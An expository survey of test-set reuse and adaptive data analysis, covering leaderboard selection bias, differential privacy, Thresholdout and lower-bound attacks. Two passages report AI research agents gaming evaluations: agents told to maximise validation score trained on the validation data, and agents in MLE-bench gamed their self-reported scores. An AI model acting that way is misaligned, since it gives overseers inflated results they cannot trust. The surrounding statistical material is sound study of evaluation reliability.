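The attack works best when labels are coin flips. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt studied labels with m equally likely classes in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that k queries to a test set of n examples can inflate the test accuracy by at most about √(k/(nm)), as long as k is below about n/m. The same inflation therefore takes at least on the order of m times as many queries as it does with two classes. Their efficient attack achieves only √(k/(nm²)),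 and they conjecture that no attack that treats each test example separately can do better.

A real attacker usually has some information about the correct labels before making any queries. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a good model usually ranks the right one near the top, so the attacker can restrict the guesses to the model's top two or three labels. Using such methods, Feldman and colleagues' best attack inflated accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet test images by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. The coin-flip formula gives 10 points for the same numbers. They add that a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

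### What happened to reused benchmarks

Researchers have reused popular test sets for years with much less harm than the worst case allows. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11–14% on the new ImageNet images. But models that were better on the old images were also better on the new ones. If the old gains had come from fitting the quirks of particular test images, they would have disappeared on the new ones. Most of the drop seems to reflect a shift in the distribution of images rather than overfitting, and such a shift changes the population error.

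*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers over a hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, participants could repeatedly score their submissions on a public set of labels, while a separate private set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier examined a single competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored on 3,600 public labels. The leading entries did slightly better on the private labels than on the public ones, but random variation between the two sets could explain the difference.

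### Picking the best of many

Some practices that people call overfitting to the test set involve only one round. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. In every run they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate), trained a model with each, and compared choosing the best model by its score on the test set with choosing it by its score on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but the effect was small compared with other sources of variation, such as how the data was split. The architectures' rankings barely changed when all of them had this advantage.

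The union bound explains why the effect was small. The settings did not depend on any test score, so the winner is one of 30 models fixed in advance. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, all 30 gaps are below 1.9 points with probability at least 95%. The result is reassuring about this kind of tuning but is weak evidence about what happens when researchers use each test score to design the next model.

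Selection is harder to correct for when the number of candidates is secret. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several variants there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

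To see how much luck contributes, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. If that range is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that difference may be real. If the company releases the variant that is actually better, only the luck in its score is bias. The paper's simulation leaves the size of the gain unclear, because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

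The bias comes from publishing only the highest score, not from adaptive reuse of data, since each variant gets new votes. A reader who knew that 27 variants had been tested could widen the interval accordingly, but a reader who sees one score doesn't know which k to use in the formula. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Collecting new votes for the winner after the selection would also remove this bias.

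They also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. No concentration inequality can be used to detect this kind of advantage, because the model really is better on prompts like Arena's. But its score doesn't measure general quality.

### Why ordinary analysts do less harm

The majority-vote attack needs many deliberately useless submissions and uses all their scores. Ordinary analysts submit models they expect to be good and mostly pay attention to the best result so far. Blum and Hardt based a leaderboard rule, the Ladder, on this habit. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, a margin of η allows only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. This leaves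 few possible sequences of answers, so the union bound over them stays useful. With a suitable margin, the published best score stays within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of its true value, whatever the analyst does. An analyst who reacts only to clear improvements gets much the same protection on an ordinary leaderboard.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation on AI research agents. The agents worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. They ran up to several hundred experiments per task and saw a validation score after each. Scores on a separate holdout set rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting. The researchers then replaced the validation score with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the previous best, and the agents did as well or slightly better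 on all eight tasks.

One-bit answers allow a concrete guarantee. With at most 50 queries and 7 improvements, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% overall confidence, the tolerance is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 at the seventh improvement.

Good strategies were also easy to describe. A second agent received only the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy, at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with no access to the validation set. It came within 5% of the first agent's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary this short cannot contain much information about particular validation examples. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a union bound over all such summaries gives a tolerance of about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples. This guarantee covers only the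 second agent's model, but the close match suggests that the first agent's strategy was also simple.

When the researchers instead gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This was often because the agent had trained on the validation data. The second agent could not reproduce these gains from a short summary.

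Other explanations rely on assumptions about the analyst or the models. The models people submit often make the same mistakes, which makes the union bound less wasteful. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, discuss work by Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt on "natural" analysts, whose adaptivity is limited, for instance because they give more weight to recent results than to old ones. Such limits may explain why the worst case does not occur in practice, but they provide a guarantee only if someone can verify how the analyst behaves.

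Automated research may be less benign outside controlled settings. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports on agents in MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions. Choosing an agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raises the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap partly to reuse of the validation set and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores. The harm is probably smaller than the gap, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that got lucky on the test set.

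Reacting only to clear improvements also protects less when a benchmark has several criteria, because a submission can then be the best in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ran a version of the majority-vote attack on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission used a random rule to send each prompt to one of two existing models, and the final submission followed the majority vote of the rules that had earned a favourable result.

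When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the 90th-percentile gap across trials between the published best score and the best held-out score averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks. In 49% of trials, the final submission was a false winner, meaning it ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. When the leaderboard instead released the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks, the gap rose to 8.4 points and the share of false winners to 95%. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most developers would make by hand. It is not known how often ordinary development produces the same effect.

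## Restoring the guarantee by adding noise to the answers

The majority-vote attack works because every exact score reveals whether a random classifier does better or worse than chance on the sample. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in which a trusted party keeps the sample and never shows it to the analyst. For each statistical query, the party computes the empirical average, adds a random number and returns only the sum. Each answer becomes a little less accurate, but the answers together reveal much less about the sample.

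Suppose n = 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A random classifier's score typically differs from 50% by only half a point, so the noise mostly hides whether the score was above or below 50%. After 1,000 queries, the attacker's majority vote reaches a test accuracy of about 52.4%, compared with 60% without noise, and reaching 60% takes 17 times as many queries. An attacker can also average the noise away by repeating a query, so any guarantee of this kind has to limit the total number of queries, counting repeats.

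The noise has to be random. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method, such as rounding, fail after roughly n queries. Efficient randomised methods can handle about n².

### Differential privacy

To calculate how much noise is enough, we need a measure of how much the answers depend on any one example. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced such a measure in 2006, to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure M is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one data point and every set E of possible outputs,

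P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + γ.

Most papers write δ instead of γ, but here δ is the failure probability of the whole guarantee. The probabilities are over M's random choices, with the dataset held fixed. When M answers a series of queries, its output is the complete transcript of queries and answers, and the inequality must hold whatever strategy the analyst uses.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, replacing one data point changes the probability of any transcript by at most about 1%. A nonzero γ, which should be tiny, allows rare outputs that reveal more about that data point.

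Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, so anything computed from a private output without looking at the data again is just as private. The analyst's next query is computed from earlier answers, so if those answers are private, the choice of query is private too. The method therefore needs no assumptions about the analyst, who may even be adversarial.

### How much noise, and what it costs

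Replacing one of n examples changes an average of values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. The Laplace mechanism adds noise Z with density exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), where b sets the scale. Shifting this density by 1/n changes its height at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/(nb)), so a single answer is private with

ε₀ = 1/(nb) and γ = 0.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. Large noise values are then rarer, but the ratio of the two densities is unbounded in the tails, so γ must be positive.

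Over k answers, the privacy losses add up to at most kε₀. This simple sum is pessimistic. The loss from one answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets, and it can be positive or negative. It lies between −ε₀ and ε₀ and has an average of at most ε₀²/2, even given all earlier answers. The total therefore behaves like a random walk with a slight drift, and a martingale version of Hoeffding's inequality shows that k answers are together (ε, γ)-private with

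ε = ε₀√(2k ln(1/γ)) + kε₀²/2.

For small ε₀, the privacy loss grows with √k rather than k. With b = 0.01, n = 10,000 and γ = 10⁻⁶, ε₀ is 0.01, and 1,000 answers have a total ε of 1.7 instead of 10. With a million examples and the same noise, ε₀ falls to 0.0001 and the total to 0.017. More data improves privacy because each example has less influence on the average.

### Why private answers are accurate for the population

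So far the noise has only protected the sample, but the analyst wants to know about the population. By the transfer theorem, answers that are differentially private and close to the empirical averages are also close to the population averages.

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, gave a version with small constants. Suppose M is (ε, γ)-differentially private and, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within α₀ of the query's empirical average. Then for any analyst and any positive c and d, the probability that some answer misses its population average by more than

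α₀ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

is at most β/c + γ/d.

The proof uses a thought experiment in which, after the last answer, a new dataset replaces the real one. The new dataset is drawn from the posterior, the conditional distribution of the dataset given the completed transcript. The new dataset and the transcript therefore have the same joint distribution as the real dataset and the transcript, so any property that holds for the original pair with probability 1 − β also holds for the new pair with probability 1 − β.

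The next step is to show that the answers are close to the posterior averages, which are the queries' expected empirical averages on the redrawn dataset. Suppose a transcript contains an answer more than α₀ + c above its posterior average. The answer then exceeds the empirical average on the redrawn dataset by more than α₀ + c in expectation. Subtracting α₀ from this excess leaves a quantity that averages more than c and is at most 1, so it is positive with probability greater than c. Whenever it is positive, the accuracy promise fails on the redrawn dataset. Since the promise fails with probability at most β overall, these transcripts have a total probability of at most β/c. The same reasoning covers answers that are too low.

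Privacy has played no part yet. It shows that the posterior averages are close to the population averages. By Bayes' rule, for any position i in the dataset and any value x,

P(Xᵢ = x | transcript) / P(Xᵢ = x) = P(transcript | Xᵢ = x) / P(transcript).

If γ = 0, the right-hand side lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, because changing one data point changes the probability of the transcript by at most a factor of e^ε. Seeing the transcript therefore makes no value of a data point much more or less likely than it was in the population, so the posterior average of any query with values between 0 and 1 is within e^ε − 1 of the population average. A positive γ adds 2d to the tolerance and γ/d to the failure probability. The theorem follows from adding the distance between the answer and the posterior average to the distance between the posterior average and the population average.

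The argument relies on concentration of the noise, both for the √k growth of the privacy loss and for α₀, and never applies Hoeffding's inequality to the data. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a union bound over the k noise terms gives α₀ = σ√(2 ln(2k/β)). Dividing β by c therefore widens α₀ only modestly, even when c is large. With k = 1,000, cutting β from 0.05 to 0.00005 widens α₀ by less than 30%.

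Bassily and colleagues had already proved a transfer theorem with a different thought experiment, in which the whole analysis is run about 1/δ times, each time on a separate sample, and a monitor who knows the true distribution picks the worst answer from all the runs. If a single run gave a bad answer with probability above δ, the monitor would probably find one. But changing one data point affects only one run, so the monitor's choice is as private as a single run. A private procedure cannot, on average, pick a query on which its own sample is badly misleading, so each run must be reliable. This argument gives the right growth rates, but its constants are large.

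### The classic sample size

For a tolerance of α, both parts of the error have to be of order α. The term e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so ε must be about α. The noise must also be about α, and by the composition formula k answers need noise of scale √k/(nε). Ignoring constants and logarithms,

√k/(nα) = α, so n = √k/α².

The first analysis, by Dwork and colleagues, required a sample size of order √k/α^2.5, which Bassily and colleagues improved to √k/α². Using fresh data for every query requires k/α². Solving the improved bound for α gives a tolerance of order k^(1/4)/√n, compared with √(k/n) for exact answers.

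For an analysis with few rounds, another method from Dwork and colleagues can need even fewer examples, about r log k/α² for r rounds. With ten rounds and a million queries, r ln k is 138 while √k is 1,000. To choose between the two methods, the person answering the queries has to know an upper limit on r. Liu and colleagues designed a tool that computes such a limit from the analysis code before it runs.

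All these savings require a lot of data. At a tolerance of 10 points and δ = 0.05, the formula of Jung and colleagues needs fewer examples than fresh batches only above about 300 queries, the point at which both need about 140,000 examples. Earlier proofs improved on fresh batches only with far larger datasets. For a benchmark with 50,000 examples and 1,000 adaptive queries, the best choice of noise has a standard deviation of about 2 points and guarantees a tolerance of about 23 points. Splitting the benchmark into 1,000 batches gives a tolerance of 33 points, and if the queries had been fixed in advance, the tolerance would have been 1 point. A tolerance of 23 points is too wide for a useful leaderboard, which helps to explain why Jung and colleagues found that this literature had "had little impact on practice".

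Part of the problem is that differential privacy guards against the worst query on the worst dataset. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, point out that answers could encode the entire sample without harm if the analyst never used this information to choose later queries. They express the harm as a covariance between the next query and a measure of how much the past answers reveal about each data point. They use this to prove that, given a known limit on the variance of the queries, the sample size for Laplace and Gaussian noise need only grow with that variance rather than the square of the queries' range. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the variance of a single outcome is about 0.01, while the squared range is 1.

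### The reusable holdout

An analyst usually has training data to explore freely and needs the protected sample only as a check. In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm for this case called Thresholdout. It takes a training set, a holdout set, a threshold T, a noise scale b and a budget B. Before the first query it adds Laplace noise of scale 2b to T. For each query it then does the following:

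1. Stop if the budget B is used up.
2. Compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold plus fresh Laplace noise of scale 4b, return the training average.
4. Otherwise return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale b, reduce B by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

The analyst already has the training set, so an answer from step 3 reveals only that the two averages are close. The privacy loss of this type of noisy comparison, known as AboveThreshold, does not depend on how many comparisons come out below the threshold. Only the answers in step 4 use up the budget. For any number of queries, the total privacy loss is at most 2B/(bn), where n is the size of the holdout set.

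Dwork and colleagues proved that, with suitable T and b, all answers are within α of the population average with probability 1 − δ, provided that fewer than B queries have a training average off by more than α/2. The size of the holdout set must be of order ln(k/δ)/α² times the smaller of B and roughly √B. Adaptive queries that do not overfit the training set do not count toward B, so the number of queries can be exponential in n as long as the analyst overfits fewer than about n² times.

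They tested a version of Thresholdout on synthetic data with 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. An ordinary holdout set put the classifier's accuracy at over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 percentage points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the best combination of them would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had not hidden the real pattern.

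The experiment used less noise than the theorem requires because the theorem's constants make the necessary holdout set impractically large. For 1,000 queries with a budget of ten, a tolerance of 10 points and δ = 0.05, the holdout set would need about 17 million examples, while fresh data for all 1,000 queries would take only about 530,000. The experiment is evidence that the mechanism works at practical noise levels against one particular analyst, which is much less than the theorem guarantees.

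### Answers that differ from the empirical average

The classic sample size contains 1/α² because both the noise and the privacy loss have to be of order α. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, found a way around the limit on the privacy loss. Their mechanism needs about

√k/α + 1/α²

examples, ignoring logarithms, which nearly matches the known lower bounds. They verified the result in Lean, a computer proof checker.

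They start from the fact that a good answer need not be close to the empirical average. If the total privacy loss is a constant such as 0.3 instead of α, about √k/α examples are enough to keep the noise below α. The analyst may then find queries whose empirical averages are wrong by much more than α. But by the Bayes' rule argument, the transcript still makes each value of a data point more or less likely by a factor of at most about e^0.3. Weighting each example by the inverse of its factor would undo this distortion. Gribelyuk and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single set of nearly equal weights gives accurate weighted averages for every query in the transcript.

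Nobody can compute these weights directly, because that would require knowing the population. The mechanism moves towards them by dividing the work between three components:

- The estimator predicts the answer to each query with a weighted average over its examples, starting from equal weights.
- The corrector compares this prediction with an estimate from separate examples and reports whether it is about right, too low or too high.
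- The learner changes the weights after each reported error. If the prediction was too low, examples on which the query has a high value gain weight. A penalty keeps the weights close to equal, and no example may have more than eight times the average weight.

The limit on the number of corrections does not depend on k. Gribelyuk and colleagues track a quantity that compares the current weights with the ideal ones. It starts at no more than ε², is never negative, and falls by at least a constant times α² with every correction, so there can be at most about ε²/α² corrections. With α = 0.01 and a constant ε, this is of order 10,000, even if the analyst makes a million queries. The corrector uses AboveThreshold, so reports that a prediction is about right add almost nothing to the privacy loss, as in Thresholdout.

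A single corrector that relied on plain averages would still need too many examples, about 1/α³, because its own privacy loss would have to stay of order α through about 1/α² corrections. Gribelyuk and colleagues let the corrector learn as well and use another block of examples to check it, and so on up a chain of about log(1/α) blocks. From one block to the next, the permitted privacy loss halves and the number of corrections falls to a quarter. The number of examples a block needs is proportional to the square root of its number of corrections, divided by its privacy loss, so the two changes cancel and every block needs about 1/α². The last block keeps equal weights throughout, which it can do because it has to support only a handful of corrections.

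When two neighbouring blocks disagree, the learner adjusts both, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The comparisons then start again from the first block. Once all neighbours agree, the mechanism releases the first block's weighted average plus Laplace noise. Only this block has to release k numbers, which accounts for the √k/α in the sample size. For up to about 1/α² adaptive queries, the total sample size is of the same order as for a single query, apart from logarithmic factors.

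### A million queries at one percentage point

The table compares the methods for k = 1,000,000 and α = 0.01. The third column leaves out all constants and logarithms. The last column includes them, at δ = 0.05. Its values come from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound for fresh data, the formula of Jung and colleagues for classic noise, and the constants in the proof by Gribelyuk and colleagues for the new mechanism.

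| Method | Scaling | Examples by scaling alone | Examples with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for every query | k/α² | 10 billion | 88 billion |
| Classic noise | √k/α² | 10 million | 1.1 billion |
| New mechanism | √k/α + 1/α² | 110,000 | about 10¹⁸ |

Ignoring constants, the new mechanism needs about 90 times less data than classic noise, but with the constants from the proof it needs about a billion times more. Most of the 10¹⁸ comes from the last block in the chain, whose privacy loss has to be extremely small. The proof is meant to establish the growth rate and uses generous constants, so a tighter analysis would probably reduce this number a great deal. For now, the result shows how the required sample size scales with k and α, but it is too loose for choosing the size of a test set.

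### What the method demands in practice

The guarantee requires someone to hold the data and answer queries honestly. The analyst must not see the protected examples, because the guarantee covers only what the analyst learns from the noisy answers. The noise must also stay secret, because an analyst who can predict it, for example by knowing the random number generator's seed, can subtract it and recover the exact averages.

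People who only read the results also have to trust this intermediary. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) studies the related question of when the results of an adaptive analysis can be certified with less data than the analysis needed.

The intermediary also needs a query budget. The right amount of noise depends on k, so someone must choose k, or an upper limit on it, before the first answer. All queries to the dataset count towards the same k, even if they come from 100 teams that share what they learn or from one person with 100 accounts. Once the budget runs out, the guarantee covers no further answers, and continuing safely requires new data. Thresholdout relaxes this by counting only queries that overfit, but nobody knows in advance how many of those there will be.

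Finally, users have to accept noisy answers. With a noise standard deviation of 2 points, a developer cannot tell from one answer whether a change improved a model by half a point, and asking again uses up more of the budget.

Rogers and colleagues propose a method for datasets that are too small for the worst-case formulas to be useful. It uses one part of the data to estimate an answer and a confidence interval, using any heuristic that works well, and the other part to check them. It stops when a check fails. The checks keep the intervals valid, and with an ordinary analyst the intervals can be far narrower than the theory alone would allow. A determined attacker can cause checks to fail, so the method may stop early.

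## How many adaptive queries can be answered

With n examples and a constant tolerance, such as 10 percentage points, a mechanism (the procedure that holds the data and answers the queries) can answer about n adaptive queries by using fresh data for each one, or about n² by adding noise. In general, no mechanism can answer many more than n². The table lists this limit and some related ones, ignoring constants.

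| What produces the answers | Queries before an error | Conditions for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficient mechanism | n² | Secure encryption exists, and there are far more possible data points than examples |
| Any mechanism at all | n² | Each data point is about n² bits long |
| Any mechanism without random choices | n log n | The analyst has unlimited computing power, and data points are even longer |
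| Empirical averages plus noise, on correlated data | n | The data can contain many copies of the same point |
| Any rule that uses only r fixed linear measurements of each input | r² | Inputs have more than 40r coordinates |

### Recovering the sample from the answers

The majority-vote attack succeeds against exact empirical averages, but a general limit requires an attack that works against every defence. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) gave the first such attack. The attacker works out from the answers which data points are in the sample, then asks a query on which those points are unrepresentative. This takes slightly more than n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced the number to about n², which matches the number of queries that a defence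 can answer by adding noise.

Both attacks use a population of equally likely points, many times larger than the sample. The attacker knows the population but not which n points the mechanism holds. To find them, the attacker borrows a technique for tracing pirated films, in which a company hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Customers who combine their copies to make a pirated version can mix their marks, but where all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated version carries it too. If the patterns are suitable, the company can trace the pirated version to at least one of the customers who made it. In the attack, the sampled points correspond to those customers and the mechanism's answers to the pirated version.

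Steinke and Ullman's attacker repeats four steps:

1. Choose a probability p at random, give each point in the population the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and submit these values as a query. In most queries p is exactly 0 or 1, so all points get the same value.
2. Round the answer to "high" or "low".
3. Update a score for each point. After a high answer, points with the value 1 gain and points with the value 0 lose. After a low answer, it is the other way round.
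4. When a point's score passes a fixed threshold, mark the point as sampled and give it the value 0 in all later queries.

If every sampled point has the value 1, the whole population might too, so the mechanism has to answer close to 1. Accurate answers therefore have to correlate with the values of the sampled points, and the total score of these points rises by at least a constant amount per query on average. After k queries, the average sampled point has a score of order k/n. The answers cannot depend on the values of unsampled points, so an unsampled point's score is a random walk, typically of order √k. The scores of the two groups separate once k/n exceeds √k, that is, once k exceeds n².

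A marked point's score stops rising, but the total score must keep growing as long as the answers are accurate, so every sampled point must eventually pass the threshold. The attacker can then submit either a query that is 0 everywhere or one that is 1 on all unmarked points. Both queries are 0 on every sampled point, but the population average is 0 for the first and close to 1 for the second, so any answer the mechanism gives will be wrong for one of them.

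Hardt and Ullman's attack starts again with a new code after each point it finds, so it needs n times as many queries as Steinke and Ullman's, which keeps its running scores. A mechanism would gain little by giving up accuracy on some queries, because the n² limit also applies to mechanisms that are accurate on only slightly more than half of them.

With the parameters in Steinke and Ullman's construction, the attack takes about 4 million times n² queries if the attacker may wrongly mark at most one unsampled point in 1,000. The proof shows how the limit grows with n, but it is too loose to predict when a particular test set will fail.

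The attack also recovers nearly the whole sample, so n² is also a threshold for privacy. A mechanism can be both accurate and differentially private below that threshold, but any efficient mechanism that stays accurate above it reveals almost all of its data. Steinke and Ullman conclude that a mechanism for arbitrary queries might as well be differentially private, since giving up privacy would not let it answer many more queries.

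A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries that can be answered. To answer k queries within a tolerance α, Gribelyuk and colleagues need a sample size of √k/α + 1/α², which is close to the best possible. For large samples, this allows about α²n² queries with n examples. With 100,000 examples and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about a million queries, again ignoring constants.

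### Computing power and the size of the domain

The scoring argument assumes that the mechanism is "natural", meaning that it uses a query's values only at the points in its sample. A mechanism that adds noise to the empirical average is natural. For natural mechanisms, the n² limit holds without any assumption about computing power. But a query is a complete function, so a mechanism could also evaluate it at points outside the sample. In the attack above, the mechanism could find the population average by averaging the query over every point where the query specifies a value.

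Hardt and Ullman use encryption to hide a query's values at points outside the mechanism's sample. Each data point includes its own secret key, and the query lists its values in encrypted form, one entry per point. To evaluate the query at a point, the mechanism decrypts the corresponding entry with that point's key. It has keys only for the points in its sample, so it can't read the other values, and an efficient mechanism has to behave almost like a natural one. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

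A mechanism with unlimited computing power could break ordinary encryption, but not encryption that never reuses a key bit. Steinke and Ullman's limit therefore still applies to such a mechanism if each data point is about n² bits long, which leaves room for a new key bit for every query. Some real datasets do have far more features than examples, such as the genetic studies Hardt and Ullman mention, with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

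Adaptivity does little harm when there are few possible data points. Suppose each example consists of ten yes-or-no features, so only 1,024 different examples are possible. There are then 2^1024 possible queries with values 0 and 1, and a union bound can cover all of them. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, every query's empirical average is within 1.9 percentage points of its population average. This bound holds for whichever of these queries the analyst chooses, even after reading the whole sample.

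Between these extremes, the number of queries that can be answered depends heavily on computing power. With 100 yes-or-no features, the union bound over all queries is useless, but a mechanism can keep a running estimate of the whole population and correct it when a query exposes an error. Gribelyuk and colleagues' version needs a sample of order √(log|U|)/α², where |U| is the number of possible data points, and the sample size grows only with powers of log k. At a tolerance of one percentage point, this is about 83,000 examples, ignoring constants and other logarithms. But the mechanism has to store a weight for each of about 10³⁰ possible data points. By the encryption argument, no efficient algorithm can replace it for all populations.

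The attacker in these proofs chooses the population and knows everyone's secret key, which may be an unrealistic advantage. In 2023, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Eliad Tsfadia studied a game in which someone else chooses the population and the attacker does not get the population's secrets. According to Cohen and colleagues, answering many more than n² queries is still hard in that game.

### Why the mechanism needs random choices

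The attack that limits deterministic mechanisms to roughly n queries is tailored to each mechanism. Cohen and colleagues construct a population of 20n equally likely points and an analyst with unlimited computing power. With probability at least 90%, this analyst forces the mechanism into an error of more than 10 percentage points within about n log n queries.

The proof is easiest to follow for natural mechanisms. The analyst keeps a list of every dataset that would have produced the answers so far. Because the mechanism makes no random choices, the analyst can calculate its answer to any query on each listed dataset. A query is separating if there is no accurate answer that the mechanism would give on more than 90% of these datasets. Asking a separating query removes at least a tenth of the list, unless the mechanism answers inaccurately and so fails.

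To find a separating query, the analyst first finds the points that occur in at least 80% of the listed datasets. Each dataset has n points, so there are at most 1.25n of these common points. The analyst then considers a series of queries, starting with one that is 1 on the common points and 0 elsewhere. Its population average is at most 0.0625, so an accurate answer is below 0.2. Each later query switches one more point from 0 to 1. The last query is 1 everywhere, so an accurate answer to it is at least 0.9.

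If more than 10% of the datasets give a wrong answer to the first or last query, that query is separating. Otherwise, at some step, most of the datasets go from an answer of at most 0.5 to one above 0.5. A natural mechanism's answer can change only for datasets that contain the point switched at that step, and at most 80% of the datasets contain it. If more than 90% of the datasets agreed on an answer before the step, more than 10% of all datasets keep that answer after it, so 90% cannot share a new one. Therefore, one of the two queries on either side of the step is separating.

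With n = 10,000, the list starts with about 10^53,000 datasets. If each query removes a tenth of the remaining datasets, the analyst needs about 1.2 million queries to isolate the true one, while n² is 100 million. The analyst then knows the sample and can ask a query that overfits it. No real computer could store such a list, so the attack requires an analyst with unlimited computing power.

Secret noise defeats this attack because the same dataset can then produce many different answers, so one answer no longer rules out many datasets. But if the mechanism uses only b random bits, the analyst can list every combination of a dataset and a b-bit string, and the attack takes about n log n + b queries. A mechanism that answers about n² queries therefore needs about n² random bits, and known mechanisms need only roughly this many.

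Extending the result beyond natural mechanisms was harder. Encryption does not work because a deterministic mechanism could use the encrypted entries as a source of random bits. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each population point at a random position in a row and fill the other positions with random bits. The row is so long that the mechanism's answers can barely depend on most individual positions, including the hidden one. They obtained this part of the proof with ChatGPT.

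An analyst with ordinary computing power is a much smaller threat. The sample is itself random, so a deterministic mechanism can extract random bits from it. Cohen and colleagues divide half of the sample into blocks and compare the first half of each block with the second half in alphabetical order. If the first half comes earlier, the block gives a 1, and if it comes later, a 0. Both orders of the two halves were equally likely, so each block gives a fair coin toss. (If at least 95% of the sample is a single repeated value, the mechanism instead answers each query with the query's value at that point.)

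With 10,000 examples, half of the sample yields about 70 random bits. A pseudorandom generator uses these bits as a seed and stretches them into as many bits as the noise requires, and the mechanism uses that noise to answer queries from the other half. With n examples, it can answer about n² queries, like a mechanism with true randomness. If an efficient analyst could make it fail, running that analyst against the mechanism would efficiently distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which a secure generator rules out. This argument doesn't cover an analyst with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible seed.

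Software usually generates its noise pseudorandomly, so the n log n limit is not a practical danger if the generator is cryptographically secure and its seed is long enough and secret. Seventy bits would be short by cryptographic standards, but the researchers think it may be possible to extract many more.

### Correlated data

The n² figure for noisy averages assumes independent examples. Without independence, even one query fixed in advance can be impossible to answer. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, give an example with two populations. In both, half of all datasets contain only the value ½. The other half contain only 0s in one population and only 1s in the other. A mechanism that receives a dataset of ½s cannot tell whether the population average is ¼ or ¾.

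In 2016, Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund proposed excluding such cases by letting the analyst ask only concentrated queries. The empirical average of a concentrated query on a fresh dataset is within some width w of the population average, except with a small stated probability. If the queries are fixed in advance, their empirical averages are accurate by definition, however strong the correlations in the data. One might hope that noise would again allow about n² adaptive queries if the queries are as concentrated as they would be with independent data.

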